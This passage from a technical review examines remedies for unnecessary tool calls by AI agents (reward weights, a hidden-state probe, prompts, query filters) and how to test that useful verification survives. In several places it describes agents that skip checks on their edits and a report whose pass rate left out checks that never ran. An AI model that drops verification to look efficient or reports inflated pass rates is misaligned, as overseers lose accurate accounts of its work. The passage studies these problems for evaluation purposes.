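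The table compares training with and without this necessity weight. Calls per question are the published number of turns minus one for the final answer.

| Benchmark | Necessity weight | Calls per question | Necessary calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDR | Without | 12.7 | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| VideoDR | With | 10.7 | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| VDR-EE | Without | 14.4 | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| VDR-EE | With | 12.3 | 74.5% | 55.2% |

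On VideoDR, unnecessary calls fell from about 5.8 to 2.5 per question, while necessary ones rose from about 6.9 to 8.1. The weight seems to have improved the choice of calls as well as reducing their number. But the evaluation uses the same test of necessity as the reward, which favours the agent trained with it. That test also counts a reasonable search that finds nothing as unnecessary, so some of the removed calls were probably reasonable.

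Reducing the credit for avoidable calls from 0.5 to 0.2 cut calls on VideoDR to 9.1, but accuracy fell to 61.0%. With only 100 questions, part of that drop could be chance. Even the agent trained with the necessity weight took 11.7 turns, up from 10.2 after SFT, so this reward made calls more useful but did not reverse the overall increase.

### Using the model's internal signal

Sun and colleagues change the agent's behaviour without retraining the model. Their method, Probe and Prefill, uses the linear probe described earlier, which predicts from the model's hidden state whether it needs a tool. It has three steps:

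1. The model reads the task, and the probe estimates the probability that a tool is necessary.
2. The scaffold compares this probability with a threshold chosen by the developer.
3. The scaffold starts the model's reply with a sentence stating either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest.

The probe learns from 900 tasks that the model has attempted without tools. It adds less than a millisecond per task, but it needs access to the model's hidden state and control over the start of its reply. Raising the threshold avoids more calls but increases the risk of skipping needed ones.

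With a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3-4B's calls on 2,250 tasks fell by 38%, from 2,118 to 1,309, and its accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Across six models, calls also fell by an average of 38%, and accuracy by 1.7 points. The table compares this method with two prompts, using averages over the same models.

| Control | Easy tasks: calls per task, accuracy | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | −0.55, −6.3 points | −0.47, −7.9 points | −0.35, −11.1 points |
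| Prompt to use no tools | −0.72, −18.1 points | −0.72, −26.7 points | −0.69, −41.4 points |
| Probe and Prefill | −0.66, −1.1 points | −0.54, −3.4 points | −0.24, −0.8 points |

The prompts removed both needed and unneeded calls, while Probe and Prefill mostly removed calls on easier tasks. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool did not solve the problem either. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but almost never made a valid call.

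The averages combine results that differ widely between models. Probe and Prefill lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 9.8 points and raised Llama-3.3-70B's by 5.2. The prompt to use tools sparingly improved both Llama models slightly. A developer therefore has to test each control on the model that will use it.

The probe can also correct a model that makes too few calls. On tasks with three dependent steps, Probe and Prefill increased Llama-3.3-70B's calls by 82%, and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. On the same tasks, it reduced Qwen3-4B's calls by 75% and raised its accuracy from 82.1% to 85.3%. On a set of search questions, it removed up to 56% of searches without lowering accuracy.

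These tests show that the method can help an agent decide whether a task needs a tool. Deciding whether to reread a file at step 40 of a coding run is a different problem. A probe for that decision would need labelled examples from the middle of runs, and labelling each one would require running the agent with and without the call.

### Guidance and code search for coding agents

A prompt should work better against repeated reads and tests, because the agent can see in its context whether the code has changed. Hu and colleagues at Purdue, whose measurements of repeated work appeared earlier, tested two kinds of written guidance and a code-search tool. They ran the same four combinations of scaffold and model on 200 SWE-bench Verified issues kept out of their first analysis and on 100 SWE-bench Pro issues.

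The researchers wrote one set of guidance themselves, based on the repeated behaviours they had found, and placed it in the system prompt. It was general enough for all four combinations, and lowered the average cost per issue by 7.88% to 41.73%, depending on the combination and benchmark.

To produce the agent-written guidance, an analysis agent read the earlier runs of each combination and wrote rules based on the faults it found. A separate procedure then merged each combination's rules into one set. The largest saving was 22.32%. Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to rules that were too specific to particular runs. For example, a rule about Django's test program would help little with a plotting library, whereas advice to find the project's own test command before retrying a failed one would apply to both.

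The third remedy was structured code retrieval with CodeGraph, which had sharply reduced Claude Code's repeated reads. But the total cost rose in some settings, by up to 28.14%, because CodeGraph's long results made later model calls more expensive and Claude Code no longer saved money by sending searches to cheaper helper agents. Judged only by repeated reads, CodeGraph would have looked like an improvement even where it raised the total cost.

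All three remedies work without retraining or access to the model's internal state. The two kinds of guidance need only a prompt, while CodeGraph requires adding a tool to the scaffold. The percentages measure only cost, so a developer also has to check how many issues the agent solves.

### Blocking near-duplicate queries

A scaffold can compare each new search query with earlier ones and block it if they are too similar. A simple measure of similarity is the number of words two queries share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The nine searches for the release date of *Stray* are an example of the repetition such a filter would block. The results of the first search, "Stray game Nintendo Switch release date", already contained the answer.

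The filter could block a query if its word overlap with any query it has let through is at least 0.6, the threshold that Hu and colleagues use for similar scripts. It would then block four of the eight unnecessary searches, including one that only changed the order of the words. It would let through the other four, such as a search for an interview with the game's developer, because they use different words and word overlap can't show that the agent already had the answer.

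The same filter can block a needed search. "Population of Lyon in 2020" and "population of Lyon in 2021" are searches for different facts, but they have an overlap of 0.67. A search may also be worth repeating because the first attempt failed or the information has changed. The scaffold can reduce these risks by returning the earlier result with a warning and letting the agent search again if it gives a reason. Comparing queries by meaning would catch more rewordings, but it could also treat similar questions as the same when their answers differ.

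A filter needs no retraining and works with any model, but the agent still tends to attempt unnecessary calls. If the agent responds to every blocked call with another query, the filter may reduce search fees but increase the number of model calls.

### Comparing the remedies

The figures below come from different tasks, models and starting rates of tool use, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Some measure the number of calls, and others measure spending. The cause given for each remedy is the one it most directly addresses, but a reduction in calls or spending doesn't prove that this cause was present.

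| Remedy | Cause treated | What it needs | Saving | Accuracy change | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Misjudged knowledge or a copied habit | Retraining | 82.8% and 22.7% fewer calls | +3 and +1 points | Mathematics with Python, two models |
| Penalty per call in correct runs | Outcome-only reward | Retraining | 66.7% and 60.7% fewer calls | −1.1 and +0.9 points | Mathematics with Python, two model sizes |
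| Separate efficiency channel (Metis) | Outcome-only reward | Retraining | Calls reduced from 98% to 2% | +2.4 points compared with no efficiency weight | Image questions |
| Reward for a necessary path | Outcome-only reward | Retraining, a teacher and a judge | About 50% fewer calls | +0.1 points | Image questions with search |
| Necessity weight | Credit for calls the model could do without | Retraining and repeated tests of the model | About 15% fewer calls | +7.0 and +3.2 points | Video research, two benchmarks |
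| Probe and Prefill | Failure to act on the model's internal signal | Hidden states and control of the reply | 38% fewer calls | −1.7 points on average, −0.7 for Qwen3-4B | Short tasks, six models |
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | General overuse | Prompt | About 36% fewer calls | −8.4 points | The same short tasks |
| Developer-written guidance | Repeated work | Prompt | 7.88% to 41.73% lower cost | Figures cover cost only | Coding issues |
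| Agent-written guidance | Repeated work | Earlier runs and a prompt | Up to 22.32% lower cost | Figures cover cost only | Coding issues |
| Structured code retrieval | Poor access to code | A new tool | Up to 28.14% higher cost in some settings | Figures cover cost only | Coding issues |
| Near-duplicate filter | Repeated queries | A change to the scaffold | Four of eight unnecessary searches | Unknown | Calculation from one recorded run |

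## Checking that useful verification survives

A remedy for unnecessary calls has worked if the agent makes fewer of them, solves as many tasks as before and still runs the checks that catch its errors. Fewer calls alone are not enough. In *When2Call*, training on some examples without a call made a model too reluctant to use tools. On MCP-Atlas, removing apparent waste from the first turn made Kimi K3 fail tasks it had solved before.

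A developer can test a remedy in four steps:

1. Run the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks, changing nothing except the remedy, and count superfluous calls and solved tasks.
2. Repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.
3. Compare the versions separately on easy and hard tasks.
4. Plant faults that only a check would reveal, and count how often each version finds and repairs them.

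### How many tasks the comparison needs

When both versions attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails show a difference between them. Let $d$ be the share of such tasks and $\delta$ the true difference in success rate. The standard formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models, gives the number of tasks needed:

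$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

The value 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, which corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

The experiment on agent-written tests provides a realistic value for $d$. When Chen and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it solved 43 issues that it had previously failed and failed 56 that it had previously solved. Its result therefore changed on 99 of 500 issues, or 19.8%. To detect a true loss of two percentage points, a developer would need

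$$\frac{7.84 \times 0.198}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

paired tasks. Without pairing, each version would need about 9,200. With 500 paired tasks, the smallest loss that the developer has an 80% chance of detecting is about 5.6 points.

Software for calculating sample sizes can underestimate the number of tasks needed. Kotawala shows that a natural shortcut for paired data halves the answer with three of five common formulas and tools. In one example, with success rates of 65% and 60%, the shortcut gives 515 tasks when the correct number is 1,028.

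A comparison that finds no significant loss may have missed a real one. If both versions solved the same number of the 500 issues, the 95% interval would still run from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 3.9. To rule out an unacceptable loss, developers have to set the largest loss they would accept in advance and show that the interval includes no larger loss. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this standard to a method for making agents more efficient. For the model Kimi, the interval extended to a loss of five points, so the paper does not treat the lack of a significant decrease as evidence that performance held up.

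The acceptable drop in success rate depends on how much money the remedy saves. Repeated work cost about 12 cents per issue for Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent. If a remedy removed all of it and a solved issue is worth $20, a drop of 0.6 percentage points would cancel the saving. Detecting a drop that small would take about 43,000 paired tasks, so the developer can't judge from success rates alone whether such a remedy is worthwhile and also needs direct evidence about the checks.

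### Repeated runs and hard tasks

The same agent's score varies from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, ten times for each setting. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. Scores still varied when the model always chose its most probable next token.

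The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If chance affects each issue independently, two runs of the same unchanged agent would then disagree on about

$$2 \times 500 \times 0.015^2 = 22.5\%$$

of issues. Chance alone could therefore explain a figure like Kimi K2 Thinking's 19.8%.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference at this level of noise takes about nine complete runs of each version. That is about 4,500 attempts per version, close to the 3,900 pairs calculated above. Repeating the same tasks can therefore substitute for adding new ones, but it only makes the result more precise for the tasks in the benchmark. It can't show whether the agent has stopped making a check that matters on other kinds of task.

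Repeated attempts at one task also don't count as separate tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026) had 90 pairs of runs from only 15 tasks and correctly treated the task as the unit of analysis. Even with a generous limit of 10 points on acceptable loss, four of its six comparisons could not rule out a larger loss. Average reward fell by 0.133 in one comparison and rose by 0.133 in another comparison of the same configuration.

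The developer can judge how difficult a task is by how often the old agent solved it in earlier runs. Devstral-2, for example, solved about 49% of issues in all five attempts, 27% in some and 24% in none. The developer should use one set of runs to sort tasks by difficulty and another to compare the versions of the agent, to avoid the selection effect described earlier for easy mathematics problems.

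An average can hide a serious loss on hard tasks. Suppose a remedy doesn't change the success rate on 800 easy tasks but lowers it by 10 points on 200 hard ones. The overall success rate falls by only two points, and a test on all 1,000 tasks would probably not detect that. A test on about 235 hard tasks would be enough to detect the 10-point loss, even if 30% of results changed between versions.

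### Why short runs are not always good runs

Counting redundant steps can favour agents that skip verification. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, May 2026) rated 1,136 successful coding runs by eight models. Redundant steps appeared in 57.2% of the runs rated ideal but only 24.6% of those rated lucky.

To produce the ratings, a program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before: reading a file is exploration, but rereading it after an edit is verification. The program then merges several other successful runs on the same issue into a graph of known routes to a solution. It compares the run with this graph and calculates a score out of 100:

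$$q = 25C + 25H + 18S + 12W + 10A + 10O$$

Each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1:

- $C$ is the share of the best-matching route that the run covers.
- $H$ is high when the run moves forward with little backtracking or blind retrying.
- $S$ is the share of the route's stages, such as verification, that appear in the run.
- $W$ measures whether the stages come in a similar order.
- $A$ measures how closely the individual steps match.
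- $O$ is 1 if the final patch passes the tests.

Successful runs with at least 70 points count as ideal (229 runs), those below 47 as lucky (122) and the rest as solid (785).

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the higher rate of redundancy in good runs to their length and thoroughness. The lucky group includes 19 runs that averaged 3.2 steps, had no detected waste and made no checks. On one issue in the Requests library, Claude Opus 4.6 made an edit, stopped after four steps and scored 33. On the same issue, GPT-4o took 11 steps to fix the fault, add a test, run the relevant tests and review its changes, and it scored 88. A developer who chose training runs by length or by lack of redundancy would choose the Claude run, even though it didn't check its edit.

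The ratings are weaker evidence that the short runs were bad, because the formula gives points for following the same stages as other successful runs. A run that skips verification therefore scores lower by design, and a run that leaves out a ritual check can also lose points if most of the other runs include it. All 122 lucky runs passed the hidden tests.

Lucky runs can also be long or wasteful. The largest group, 42 runs that succeeded through repeated attempts, averaged 35.6 steps. Blind retries wasted an average of about 4.5 steps per lucky run, compared with 1.2 per ideal run. The paper reports missing verification in 94.3% of lucky runs, but by its detailed counts only 57 of the 122 had no verification step, so the larger figure must include runs with incomplete verification.

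The developer therefore has to judge a remedy by what the remaining checks can find, because neither the length of a run nor the amount of redundancy is a safe test.

### What agents' own checks catch

In a September 2026 study, Luo and colleagues found that ten terminal agents almost always check their work. They also measured how reliable those checks are. They had three judge models find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it.

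| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Solution correct when the check found no error | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 62.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
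| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time on average. A passing check was much less reliable, because the agents missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to find.

On average, about 68 of every 100 first solutions are wrong. The agent's checks expose about 42 of these, and the agent repairs about 21. In the value-of-a-check rule given earlier, $p$ is roughly 20% for the first round of checking. This estimate is somewhat high, because the agent might have found some of the errors in other ways. Still, a remedy that removed these checks to save calls could leave many errors unrepaired.

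#### Checks that can change the next action

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It wrote the missing steps and ran the compiler, which reported an error in line 13. The agent corrected that part, compiled the proof again without errors and stopped.

Both compilations were useful, although only the first led to an edit. If the second had failed, the agent would have had to revise the proof again. A third compilation of the same file would have given the same result, so it could not have changed the agent's next action.

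Some checks are useless even on new code because they would pass whether or not the code is right. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed submissions of engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the program and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In another case, GPT-5.6 Luna used an error limit larger than the structure's expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed.

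Deleting a check like this loses nothing, but the solution still needs a check that can fail. The agent also has to respond to the result. If it finds an error it can't repair, it can still report that the task is unfinished, so the check may be useful even when the final solution is wrong.

### Testing with planted faults

A developer can test whether a remedy preserves useful checks by restoring a run to the point where the agent has a complete solution and letting both versions of the agent continue from there. In the calendar example, the planted fault could be a rule that gives the wrong week only when 1 January falls on a Sunday. The code would look reasonable but fail the tests.

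The comparison needs three starting situations:

| Starting situation | What the new version should do |
|---|---|
| Unchecked solution with a planted fault | Run the tests, and find and repair the fault as often as the old version |
| Unchecked solution without a fault | Run the tests once, then submit |
| Correct solution that has just passed the same tests | Submit without running them again |

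The agent should run the tests in both unchecked cases because it can't know which solution contains the fault. An agent that checks in all three situations is still checking out of habit, while one that checks in none has lost a useful safeguard.

Planted faults have to be hard enough to distinguish the versions of the agent. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), every method caught most of the 46 planted faults, so only 12 helped answer the paper's main question. A developer can avoid this by first trying faults on the old agent and keeping those it usually finds when it can run tests and misses when the scaffold blocks testing. The final comparison should use new runs.

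This test needs far fewer cases than a comparison of success rates. If the old version finds 80% of the faults and the new version 60%, about 80 faults give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The same loss of checking might lower overall success by only one or two percentage points, because many solutions contain no fault that the tests could reveal.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* also warns that planted faults may differ from agents' real mistakes. The developer should therefore include wrong first solutions from the agent's own runs, which Luo and colleagues' replay method can identify.

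The success rate in this test should be the number of faults repaired divided by the number planted, including those the agent never checked for. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report whose pass rate included only checks that had returned a result, omitting those that never ran. With that method, an agent that stopped making most of its checks could appear as reliable as before.

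### Teaching a student to check its own solutions

If the new version misses more faults, further training may restore the checks. Copying a teacher's complete runs is a poor way to do this, because the teacher's solutions may contain different mistakes from the student's. Luo and colleagues' alternative, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), works as follows:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
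2. A stronger teacher takes over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The developer keeps the run if the final solution passes the official grader and deletes the extra instruction from the record.
4. The student trains on the teacher's part, with its own part masked.

Some of the student's solutions are already correct. In those records, the teacher makes a check, finds nothing wrong and stops, which is what an agent that makes too many final checks needs to learn.

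Luo and colleagues compared SCVD with training students to copy whole runs by the same teacher, GLM-5.2. Both training sets covered the same tasks and contained about 7,500 runs for each student. The command-line tasks, from TerminalBench 2.1, resemble the training tasks, while SWE-bench Verified tests a different kind of work.

| Student | Test | Before training | Whole teacher runs copied | SCVD |
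|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Command-line tasks | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Command-line tasks | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD did better than copying whole runs in every row. Copying made all three students worse at SWE-bench Verified, and the smallest lost 26 points. SCVD differs from copying in who wrote the first solution, but it also trains only on the end of each run and instructs its teacher to check.

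A smaller experiment changed only the model that wrote the first solution. Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% on the command-line tasks after training on continuations of its own solutions, compared with 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's. This supports using the student's own mistakes, although chance could explain part of the difference, given 89 test tasks and three runs per student.

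SCVD also reduced tool calls by 17.1%, 8.8% and 1.5% for the three students, measured on tasks that every version of a student had solved at least once. An agent can therefore learn to check more effectively while making fewer calls. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the removed calls were unnecessary.

Fewer calls did not necessarily make the agents cheaper to run. The trained students wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens, mostly because they wrote more in each turn. Total tokens still fell, slightly or substantially depending on the student, but output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. If they cost five times as much, the cost per task would rise by about 4% for the smallest student, stay about the same for the 27-billion-parameter one and rise by 24% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Discounts for cached input would make the comparison even less favourable, because the savings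 came from input tokens.
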